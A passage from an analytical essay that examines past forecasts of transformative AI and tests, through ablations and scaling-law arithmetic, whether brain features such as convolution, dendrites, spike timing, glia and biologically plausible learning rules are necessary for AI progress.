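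Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching AlexNet had become easy. Chess shows how much the choice of task matters. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report, calculated that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. The saving is far greater for playing as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs basically could not reach that level with any amount of computation.

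The simplified calculation for the 10³³ anchors shows how sensitive the date is to this one assumption.

| Improvement in algorithms | Year when training is affordable |
|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 2040 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months | 2036 |
| Requirement falls to a third every year | 2030 |

A fuller calculation gives a similar result. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the result was 2030.

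Astral Codex Ten probably understates how far Cotra's forecast fell short of actual growth. Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. But he also gives 3.6 as Epoch's figure for the growth in computation alone, and Cotra's assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year.

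His own experiment in 2022 had made the forecast look more robust than it was. He changed the weights and several economic assumptions, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he tried no rate of algorithmic progress faster than roughly the one Hernandez and Brown had measured, so he never tested the value that now seems to matter most.

A reply on the discussion forum LessWrong rejects this diagnosis and blames the method. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is nearly right. For example, five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give an answer that is wrong by a factor of about five. It fails if one guess has no connection to the truth. The critic sees the evolution anchor, in which worms account for almost all of the computation, as a sign that the process of choosing anchors went wrong. Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors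 cancel out, but this does not make the middle ones more reliable.

The critic also argues that letting models work for longer on each answer has sped up progress in a way that Cotra's model did not include, as Yudkowsky had warned. Alexander agrees that this was an important development but thinks its effect is small on a scale that spans many orders of magnitude.

Alexander is right that the error about algorithms is enough to explain why Cotra's forecast was so much later than those common today. But today's dates are also forecasts, and since nobody has built transformative AI yet, agreement with them cannot show that 10³³ FLOP was a good estimate. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is far above the lifetime anchor but below every other anchor. The lifetime anchor now looks much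 too low. The critic's objection still holds for now, because no AI system has come near the amounts of computation that Cotra weighted most heavily.

### Kokotajlo's milestone

Kokotajlo's optimist expected transformative AI, and perhaps human-level AI, within a few years of networks matching the brain in size and training. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, training an AI system had taken more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime by 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4. More than four years later, neither transformative AI nor human-level AI exists.

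The forecast is therefore running late, but it has not clearly failed, because the starting date is so uncertain. If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude corresponds to about seven years. AI passed the milestone before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 if his lowest figure is right, but only around 2025 if his highest is. If a model must also match the brain's number of connections, no published model has reached the milestone.

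Progress since 2022 gives some support to the idea behind the forecast. Networks with roughly this much training computation began to handle a wide range of intellectual work, and their successors can solve very hard mathematics problems. Anyone who expected brain-scale computation to achieve little without brain-like parts was badly wrong. But the forecast was about timing, and four years of rapid progress without human-level AI suggest that matching the brain's computation was not the last major step.

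The history of flight is consistent with such a delay, since the Wrights flew nine years after Maxim had ample engine power. A similar delay after 2022 would put human-level AI in 2031. The forecast would still be reasonably accurate, to within a decade, but most people use "a few" to mean fewer than nine years.

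## Testing necessity by removing features copied from the brain

AI passed the central estimate of the brain's computation years ago without reaching human level, so it may lack something besides computing power. Neuroscientists have many candidates for what is missing. AI systems have used a few features of the brain for long enough that researchers have since removed them and measured the difference.

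### What each kind of test can show

The human brain shows that its features together are enough for general intelligence, but not which of them are necessary, because nobody has a brain that lacks one feature, such as spikes, and keeps the rest. Fellous and colleagues call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that a body may be crucial, since every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. But before fixed-wing aircraft, the same reasoning would have implied that flight requires flapping.

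The simplest experiment to test whether a feature is necessary is to build a system without it. If the system works, the feature is not physically necessary for that task, but if it fails, something else may have caused the failure. Langley's aircraft, for example, did not flap its wings, but it fell into the Potomac for other reasons.

In an ablation, researchers remove one feature from a working system and measure what is lost. The result shows how much that system depends on the feature, but its designers chose the other parts to work with that feature, so a different design might not need it. The Wright Flyer couldn't fly without its propellers, but jet aircraft fly without any. An ablation can also make a feature look useless because another part takes over. A twin-engined airliner can fly with one engine shut down, but it still needs the other. If researchers remove part of a neural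 network after training, the remaining weights have had no chance to adapt, so it is fairer to train the reduced network from the start.

Researchers can also train two designs, one with the feature and one without, on equal data and computation. This measures how much the feature improves performance, which matters for any claim that it reduces the data or computation needed. The result holds only for the amounts of data and computation they tried. The comparison may also be unfair if they tuned one design much more than the other, or matched the number of weights instead of the amount of computation. A network that applies the same weights many times can be small and still need a lot of computation to run. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which two puzzle-solving networks had substantially different numbers of weights but needed similar amounts of computation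 to run.

### What a feature is worth in computation

As developers train larger networks on more data, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, roughly

loss = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the computation used in training. E is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows. A sets the height of the curve above that floor, and α sets how quickly the curve falls. For text, E can't be zero, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty.

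A feature that lowers only A saves computation. Suppose α is 0.05 and the feature cuts A by 20%. A network without it can reach the same loss with k times as much computation, where

k^(−0.05) = 0.8, so k = 0.8^(−20) ≈ 87

A feature that made training 87 times more efficient would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to little more than $1 million. Without it, developers could reach the same performance with training runs 87 times larger. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, that would take about 2.8 years; at 3.6-fold a year, it would take about 3.5 years. A delay of about three years is not a good reason to expect AI to stall for decades.

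The example is sensitive to α. If α were 0.15, the same 20% cut would be equivalent to only a 4.4-fold increase in computation, or about eleven months of growth at fivefold per year.

A feature that raises α becomes more valuable as networks grow. Suppose two designs perform equally well in a small trial run, approach the same floor E, and differ only in that one has a feature that raises α from 0.05 to 0.06. If C is the amount of computation in multiples of the trial run, the design without the feature needs C^1.2 to match the other design at C. That is 16 times as much computation when C is a million, and 250 times as much when C is a trillion. With any realistic amount of computation, the design with the feature can reach results that the other cannot.

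Lowering E has the most drastic effect. If E were 1.7 without a feature and 1.6 with it, no amount of computation would bring a network without the feature below 1.7. This would be excellent evidence that networks of that kind need the feature, but it is hard to obtain. Researchers have to estimate E by extending a curve from the runs they are able to do, and over a short range a lower E can look much like a steeper slope.

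### Convolution

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene, while others responded to the same edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a program called the neocognitron in 1980. Its layers alternated between units that detected a pattern and units that tolerated small shifts in the pattern's position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a related network to read handwritten postcodes. The success of AlexNet in 2012 made such networks the standard method for recognising images.

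Zador and colleagues suggest that modern networks may have come several decades after the cat experiments because so few people worked in both fields. Slow computers and a shortage of labelled pictures must also have contributed to the delay.

The central operation in these networks is convolution. A small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million weights, while the filter has nine. This reduction depends on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Even convolution copies the brain only loosely, because each neuron in the visual cortex has its own synapses, so the brain cannot slide a single set of weights across a scene.

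In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network needs these assumptions. They cut each picture into square patches and gave the patches to an ordinary transformer as if they were words in a sentence. Their vision transformer had to learn from its training pictures which patches were neighbours.

With 1.3 million training images, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million, its largest version reached 88.55% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same labelled pictures. Another convolutional network, which used those pictures without their labels, scored about 88.5%. The vision transformer took a fifth to a quarter as much processor time to train as either convolutional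 network. Other differences in training could have affected that saving, but in a controlled comparison, vision transformers still needed only a quarter to half as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

In two further comparisons, convolution helped only at small scale. A small vision transformer trained on a subset of 9 million images did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed, but on 90 million it did better. Adding convolutional layers to the front of a vision transformer helped slightly when training used little computation, but the benefit vanished for larger models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

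When C in the scaling formula is the number of training pictures, the convolutional networks in this study started with a lower loss, but their curve flattened sooner. Their built-in assumptions substituted for training pictures, so they helped most when there were few pictures to learn from.

Later work weakened both halves of this result. In 2021 Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer the same size as one of Google's on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures alone. They raised its accuracy from about 78% to 83.1%, mainly by improving the training method. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures. The best reached 90.4%, and the networks matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

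Convolution is therefore not necessary for recognising images, even though it came from the brain and worked very well for decades. It also doesn't seem to limit large networks when engineers tune them carefully. Much of the difference in 2020 evidently came from how people trained each design.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers took decades to find out how useful convolution was. In 2025, another design inspired by the brain was announced, and a simplified replacement followed four months later.

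Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based their network on three properties of the brain. Its regions form a hierarchy, the higher regions work more slowly than the lower ones, and feedback connections let the brain revise its first interpretation. Their model, HRM, accordingly has a slow part for planning and a fast part for details. Both are small transformers. If x is the puzzle, and z_slow and z_fast are lists of numbers holding the state of each part, the updates are

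z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast, z_slow, x) at every step

z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow, z_fast) once every few steps

After a few rounds, the model produces an answer. An outer loop then feeds both states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times. During training, the program adjusts the weights after every attempt.

The most prominent test was ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after a change, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

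HRM had only 27 million parameters and had never trained on ordinary text. It scored 40.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3-mini, a far larger language model, scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Wang and colleagues also reported nearly perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 1,000 training examples, but this claim combines two experiments. HRM solved 55% of the puzzles after training on 1,000 examples and nearly all of them after training on 3.8 million.

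An ordinary transformer trained on the same ARC-AGI data scored 21.0%, and HRM scored nearly twice that. But HRM had both a different architecture and an added mechanism that decides when to stop, so this comparison could not show whether the hierarchy was responsible for the higher score.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with real brains by measuring how many independent directions a network's activity varies in. The slow part scored 90 and the fast part 30, a ratio of 3.0, compared with about 2.25 between higher and lower regions of the mouse cortex. In an untrained copy of HRM, the two parts scored about the same, so the difference came from learning. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and that whether the model needs such a hierarchy is still an open question.

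ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI competition, investigated HRM in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives scores of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The drop from the public score was fairly large, but a model that had only memorised the public puzzles would have done much worse.

The analysts then replaced HRM's two-part core with a plain transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The score fell by only about five points, and with a single pass through the outer loop there was no gap. The test used 400 puzzles, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a five-point gap is not much larger than chance could produce. HRM also did more arithmetic than the plain transformer, which nobody had tuned. Both differences probably favoured HRM, so the two-part core may contribute even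 less than five points.

The outer loop mattered far more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one when both were tested with a single pass.

### A smaller model without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that HRM's biological rationale made it very hard to tell which parts helped and why. Her Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network and keeps a proposed answer and a set of working notes. It revises the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. She argued that HRM's slow state was the current answer and its fast state was the notes, so there was no need to think of them as levels of a brain.

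The new model had 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM. It scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. HRM's 32% is not comparable because it came from the hidden puzzles. The lead on ARC-AGI-1 is again small for a test of this size, but on Sudoku, where the test set contained 423,000 puzzles, the difference was very large.

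| Design | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| With separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| With the notes split into several states | 77.6% |
| With a single state for notes and answer | 71.9% |
| With HRM's shortcut for backpropagation | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

HRM traced errors back through only the last step of each part. This shortcut saved memory, and Wang and colleagues considered it more biologically plausible. But tracing errors through a whole round of revision raised the score by 31 points, so the shortcut had lowered the score more than any other feature in the table.

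The small model also did better when Jolicoeur-Martineau compared the designs with a similar number of layers per attempt. HRM solved 61.6% of the puzzles with 48 layers, and her model solved 87.4% with 42, so its advantage did not come from doing more steps either.

Neither model is close to general intelligence. Both receive a label for each puzzle and need to have trained on that puzzle's examples. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing the label with a blank or random one reduced the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy to zero. It also found that voting across 1,000 versions of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured copies, added almost 11 points to the score.

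These experiments count against HRM's two-speed hierarchy, but not against everything its designers took from the brain. Feedback was one of their three principles, and *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes most of HRM's gains to this kind of repeated processing. A defender of brain-inspired design could fairly claim feedback as a success.

But engineers can provide repeated refinement in several ways. Chollet and colleagues describe programs that write a solution, test it on the examples and rewrite it. One company, Poetiq, wrapped such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, though the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. This loop works on written text, with no feedback connections between layers. Systems may quite generally need to revise a first attempt, even if they don't all need the same circuit to do it.

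### How much AI took from neuroscience

People often cite the history of AI as evidence about its future. If most advances came from studying the brain, the next ones probably will too.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues there argue in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that neuroscience has contributed a great deal to AI. They credit the study of brains and behaviour with artificial neurons, convolution, reinforcement learning and several more recent methods. Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, disagrees. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), he concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

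They disagree partly because the word "neuroscience" is elastic. Hassabis and colleagues explicitly include psychology. This matters for temporal-difference learning, a basic method in reinforcement learning, which improves a prediction by comparing it with the next one:

V(now) ← V(now) + η[r + γV(next) − V(now)]

V is the reward the program expects from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, η sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed such methods while studying how animals learn. An animal that has learned that a bell signals food will also learn to respond to a light that precedes the bell, even if the light never comes directly before food. In the equation, the light gains value because the bell already has value. The evidence came from behaviour, without anyone looking inside a brain. In the 1990s neuroscientists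 used the same equation to explain the activity of dopamine cells. Gershman emphasises this direction of influence, from AI to neuroscience.

It is also hard to say how close an idea has to be to biology to count as borrowed. Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the randomness of real neurons, but the 2014 paper that described dropout in full gave a theory about sexual reproduction as a motivation. Hassabis and colleagues also link attention in AI to the way animals look at one part of a scene after another, while a transformer weighs all the available positions at once. The mathematics of backpropagation comes from calculus, and Čevora thinks it would be silly to claim that the method came from biology. But many of the people who first saw its importance were trying to explain the mind, so either side could cite it as an example.

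Convolution is the clearest case of AI borrowing from neuroscience, because the path from Hubel and Wiesel through Fukushima is well documented. Gershman is probably right about the typical case, but a few ideas can matter a great deal, and convolution dominated image recognition for most of a decade.

Experience replay shows that one program can depend on a feature inspired by the brain even though other programs can learn the same task without it. DeepMind's first successful program for Atari video games stored past moments of play and learned from them again later. Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of how the hippocampus trains the rest of the brain directly inspired this method. When DeepMind removed the store, the program's average score at *Breakout* fell from about 317 to 10. But in 2016 another DeepMind team trained programs to play the same games without a store, by running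 many copies of a game at once to make the experience varied enough.

Hassabis and colleagues accept this distinction, writing that "biological plausibility is a guide, not a strict requirement". They mainly argue that studying the brain helps engineers decide where to search, because the number of possible designs is vast, few are likely to work, and the brain is the only known example of general intelligence. If a method falls short and engineers then discover that the brain relies on it, they have reason to keep working on it.

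Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, similarly argues for following the brain's layout closely. He grants that machines need not obey biological constraints but expects the brain to narrow the search for a design. He would copy the connections between groups of similar neurons but leave out the chemistry inside each cell, which would complicate the design and take a lot of computation to run.

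This is sound advice for choosing research projects, particularly when nothing else is working, but it doesn't imply that searching elsewhere will fail. Čevora mentions a technique for training deep networks in which each layer starts by passing on its input unchanged. The technique made deeper networks easier to train, though it has no meaningful counterpart in the brain.

### The Bitter Lesson

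Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument against building too much into AI. Over 70 years of research, he saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from general methods, chiefly search and learning, that could use far more computation. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of chess.

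In the scaling formula, the features Sutton describes lower A but also make α smaller or E larger, so they help small systems but hinder large ones. The 2020 vision transformer results fit this description, and many people read them as another example of his lesson. DeepMind's 2023 results fit it less well, because convolution was not a handicap even with billions of images.

A feature that only lowers A is different, because Sutton's argument gives no reason to discard it. Rivals without the feature who train with 87 times the computation will catch up with what its users could do three years earlier, but its users will have improved too, because they can also spend more on computation. A company in a close race would want such a feature.

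The lesson also has less bearing on the brain than people sometimes assume, because Sutton was criticising built-in knowledge of particular subjects, such as rules for judging a chess position. A learning method taken from animals could be as general as any other, and temporal-difference learning is an example from his own work. In 2025 he again recommended animals as a model for AI.

His argument also depends on computation continuing to become cheaper and more plentiful. If the computation used in training runs only doubled each year, it would take more than six years to make up for an 87-fold saving. If it stopped growing, a network without the feature would never catch up, so a feature that is merely convenient while computation grows quickly could become decisive.

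## Spikes, dendrites and the brain's learning rules

Large language models have no spikes, dendrites or glial cells, and they learn by backpropagation, which many neuroscientists doubt the brain uses. These features of the brain are therefore not physically necessary for anything the models already do. One of them could still be necessary for something the models can't do yet, or could make AI so much cheaper that progress would stall without it.

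### Spike timing

A neuron can carry information in how often it fires or in exactly when it fires. Suppose a cell fires ten times in a second. A rate code uses only the number ten. If the receiving cell could tell which milliseconds contained the spikes, the spikes could form about 3 × 10²³ patterns, enough to carry 78 bits of information. Real neurons are too noisy to use all that capacity, but timing matters in some circuits. An owl, for example, locates a sound by the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear.

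Fellous and colleagues believe that precise timing matters much more widely, and that AI loses information by relying on graded numbers that resemble firing rates. Not all advocates of brain-like AI agree. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, wants to build AGI from sparse, all-or-nothing signals and learning rules that use only local information, but he thinks timing codes mainly serve the senses and movement and are unlikely to be fundamental to memory or symbolic thought.

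A machine can also respond to the timing of spikes without producing any. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, began with the integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simplified model that adds up its inputs and spikes at a threshold. They gave an artificial network the last 80 milliseconds of activity from 100 synapses, in one-millisecond slots. A single hidden unit, with one weight for each of the 8,000 inputs, was enough to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. The network scored a moment with a spike higher than a moment without one 99.7% of the time.

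### Computation inside dendrites

The integrate-and-fire model leaves out how inputs interact in the dendrites. Much of this interaction depends on NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that let current into the cell only when a neurotransmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised. Several neighbouring synapses active together can therefore have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Each branch then behaves somewhat like a unit with its own threshold.

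*Dendrites and Efficiency* reviews evidence that dendrites make a neuron more powerful than an artificial unit. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that a two-layer network was needed to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. One layer represented the neuron's branches and the other its cell body. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, later experiments suggest that a dendrite can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both.

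A single artificial threshold unit cannot do this. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To respond to each input alone, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To stay silent without any input, it needs b ≤ 0. Together these mean that w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, so the unit fires when both inputs are present. Two layers of such units can solve the problem.

To measure how much dendrites add, Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate a realistic neuron. They used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. The network received the same input spikes as the simulation and learned to predict its voltage and output spikes, millisecond by millisecond. It needed seven layers with 128 channels each to fit the simulation well.

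The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own brain science centre in Jerusalem, puts the number of artificial units needed to imitate one cortical neuron at 600 to 900. Human neurons may require more, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested imitated a simulated human cell less accurately than they did a rat cell.

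The size of the model needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the model's design, so artificial networks may not need hundreds of times as many units as the brain has neurons, or units with dendrites. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a unit, the ELM neuron, with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. One version also groups its inputs into branches. They compared how many adjustable values different designs needed to predict the same simulated cell's spikes well.

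| Design | Adjustable values |
|---|---|
| Network used by Beniaguev and colleagues | About 10 million |
| LSTM, an older network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 |

The cell has 1,278 inputs, so the last design needs only about six values per input. The seven layers were therefore partly due to the kind of network Beniaguev and colleagues chose. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that even for that kind, performance had nearly levelled off at four layers.

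More fundamentally, something can take a lot of computation to imitate without doing much useful computation itself. Predicting every swirl in a stirred cup of tea would take a large computer, but the swirls don't solve any problem. The imitating networks had to match individual spikes, whether or not anything in the brain depends on those details, and ELSC leaves to future work the question of which of a neuron's computational abilities the brain uses. The test would also give an odd result in reverse, because a brain would need a huge number of neurons to reproduce a chip that multiplies long numbers in a billionth of a second, yet nobody thinks brains need multiplication circuits to be intelligent.

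Evidence that dendrites improve a network's performance on a useful task would count in their favour. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, found that networks with dendrite-like connections beat ordinary ones on several image tasks while using far fewer weights. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a network with active dendrites learned several tasks much better than an ordinary network with 500,000 more weights. The ordinary network failed because what it learned for one task interfered with the others, so adding units did not help. However, the network with dendrites also kept most of its units inactive at any moment, so dendrites may not account for all of the improvement.

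Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) made the most systematic comparison of ways to divide a fixed number of weights between more units and more complicated units. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, they built networks of ELM neurons to add spoken digits and to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Intermediate designs worked best. When they quadrupled the number of weights for the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. They conclude that very simple units are not obviously the best choice.

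This is good evidence that engineers could gain something from more complex units, but the experiments were tiny compared with a modern language model. They do not show whether the gain would grow, stay the same or disappear with more computation. The advantage of convolution disappeared in some comparisons as computation increased. Simple units can also form complex ones. Spieler and colleagues found similar trade-offs in transformers, where attention already divides the work among groups of units.

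Dendrites may also solve a space problem that computers don't have. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* points out that the branching shape of dendrites gives a neuron enough surface for its many synapses in a crowded brain. A network on an ordinary chip stores its connections as numbers in memory, so its units don't need room for thousands of physical contacts.

### Neuromodulators and glia

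Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread through whole regions of the brain and change how neurons respond and learn. A simple model of their effect on a synapse is

change in strength = η × M × (activity before the synapse) × (activity after it)

where M is the level of the neuromodulator and η is again the size of the step. Without M, the synapse would strengthen whenever both cells were active. With it, the same activity can lead to a large change after an unexpected reward and to none after a dull event.

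Fellous and colleagues argue that neuromodulators control whether and how much the brain learns far more subtly than AI training does. Dopamine signals errors in predicting reward, noradrenaline shifts an animal between familiar strategies and exploration, and acetylcholine affects when synapses can change. AI has rough counterparts to some of these mechanisms. Temporal-difference learning computes a reward prediction error, and many training programs adjust the step size for each weight, though they base it on the weight's past gradients rather than on what is worth remembering.

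The workshop report lists neuromodulatory control as a goal for the next five years. The target is ambitious, but it suggests that even strong supporters of the idea do not expect it to take engineers very long. Unless the details of the chemistry turn out to matter, neuromodulation is unlikely to hold AI back for decades.

Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons in the human brain. Glial cells called astrocytes wrap around synapses, absorb neurotransmitters and respond to activity with calcium signals that can last for seconds. In 2013 Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported that mice with transplanted human glial cells learned several tasks faster than mice with transplanted mouse glia. So glia probably affect how well a brain learns.

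Whether AI needs a counterpart to glia depends on what glia contribute. *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (2023), by Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Dmitry Krotov, showed mathematically that a network of neurons and astrocytes (a type of glia) could carry out the attention step of a transformer. Nobody has shown that the brain does this. If it does, glia provide a function that AI already has by other means.

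### Quantum effects

The physicist Roger Penrose claims that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce. He starts from Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He argues that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding cannot come from following rules. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, where quantum states would combine and then collapse in a way that no program could calculate.

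If they are right, the laws of nature prevent any ordinary computer from matching a mathematician. A standard quantum computer would not help, because an ordinary computer can simulate one given enough time. But the argument from Gödel has a weak point, because mathematicians can be sure that the unproved statement is true only if they are sure the rules are consistent, and nobody can be certain that their own reasoning is consistent.

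The physics is doubtful too. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warm, wet environment would destroy quantum states in microtubules within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to respond. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and estimated 10 to 100 millionths of a second, which is still shorter than a spike.

AI's progress in mathematics is also evidence against Penrose, because mathematics was his main example. GPT-6 Astra can evidently do much of what people had attributed to mathematical insight. A defender could answer that the system gets the right results without understanding them, which may be true but is no longer an argument about capability.

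### Why backpropagation seems implausible in a brain

In backpropagation, the contribution of unit j to the network's error is

e_j = f′(a_j) × Σ w_kj e_k

where a_j is the unit's summed input and f′ is the slope of its response at that point. The sum runs over every unit k in the next layer, and w_kj is the strength of the connection from j to k. The error therefore travels backwards through the network using the same weights that carried the signal forwards.

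Synapses send signals in one direction, so a brain using backpropagation would need separate fibres to carry errors back, and each would somehow have to match the strength of a forward connection that keeps changing. Timing is also a difficulty, because a program runs the network forwards, stores the activity of every unit, sends the errors back and then changes the weights. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists these separate phases and the need for storage among the method's implausible features. It adds that the method assumes activity stays fixed while the errors arrive, whereas in living brains the signals that drive learning strongly affect activity.

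Researchers have proposed several ways around these problems. In feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, the feedback connections have fixed random weights. This works surprisingly well on simple tasks, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback changes them in roughly the right direction. A later variant sends the output error directly to every layer.

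Predictive coding starts from the idea that each layer predicts the activity of another. If h_k is the activity of layer k and f_k(h_k₋₁) is what the layer before it implies, the network tries to reduce

E = ½ Σ ‖h_k − f_k(h_k₋₁)‖²

which is half the sum of the squared mismatches. During training, the desired answer pulls on the output layer, the activity of the other layers settles into a compromise, and then each weight changes to reduce the mismatch next to it. No weight needs information from a distant part of the network.

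In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that the cortex may approximate backpropagation in a similar way. Feedback would shift the activity of neurons towards better values, and the size of the shift would determine how each synapse changes. If so, the gap between AI and the brain is smaller than the listed objections imply.

### Do brain-like learning rules work at scale?

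In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested feedback alignment and a related family of methods called target propagation. Many of these methods did well at recognising handwritten digits, but they fell far behind backpropagation on ImageNet.

A reply later that year, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018), tested return connections that match the forward weights only in sign (positive or negative). On ImageNet, this performed nearly as well as backpropagation. A brain would still need some way to keep the signs matched, but that is much easier than matching exact strengths.

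Recent work has narrowed the gap further without closing it. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed random feedback with small helper networks that learn to predict the answer from each layer's activity. They divided a 32-layer network into 4 or 16 blocks that could learn in parallel and tested it on two sets of tiny photographs, one with 10 kinds of object and one with 100. The table gives the percentage of photographs the network classified correctly.

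| Learning rule | 10 kinds, 4 blocks | 10 kinds, 16 blocks | 100 kinds, 4 blocks | 100 kinds, 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random feedback | 72.7 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 15.2 |
| Feedback from helper networks | 85.4 | 81.5 | 55.4 | 50.5 |
| Backpropagation through the whole network | 92.2 | 92.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

The helper networks make a large difference, but they make the method less brain-like because each learns by following its own gradient. On a shallower network, the new method matched backpropagation on the 100 kinds of object. Depth seems to be the main difficulty, since a simple shortcut is a worse substitute for a long chain of layers than for a short one.

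Predictive coding has come closer to matching backpropagation on a larger task. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026), Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet pictures. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the same design trained by backpropagation. They believe this is the first predictive coding network trained at that scale. A 2025 thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, had described ImageNet as a major challenge for such learning rules, "let alone large language models".

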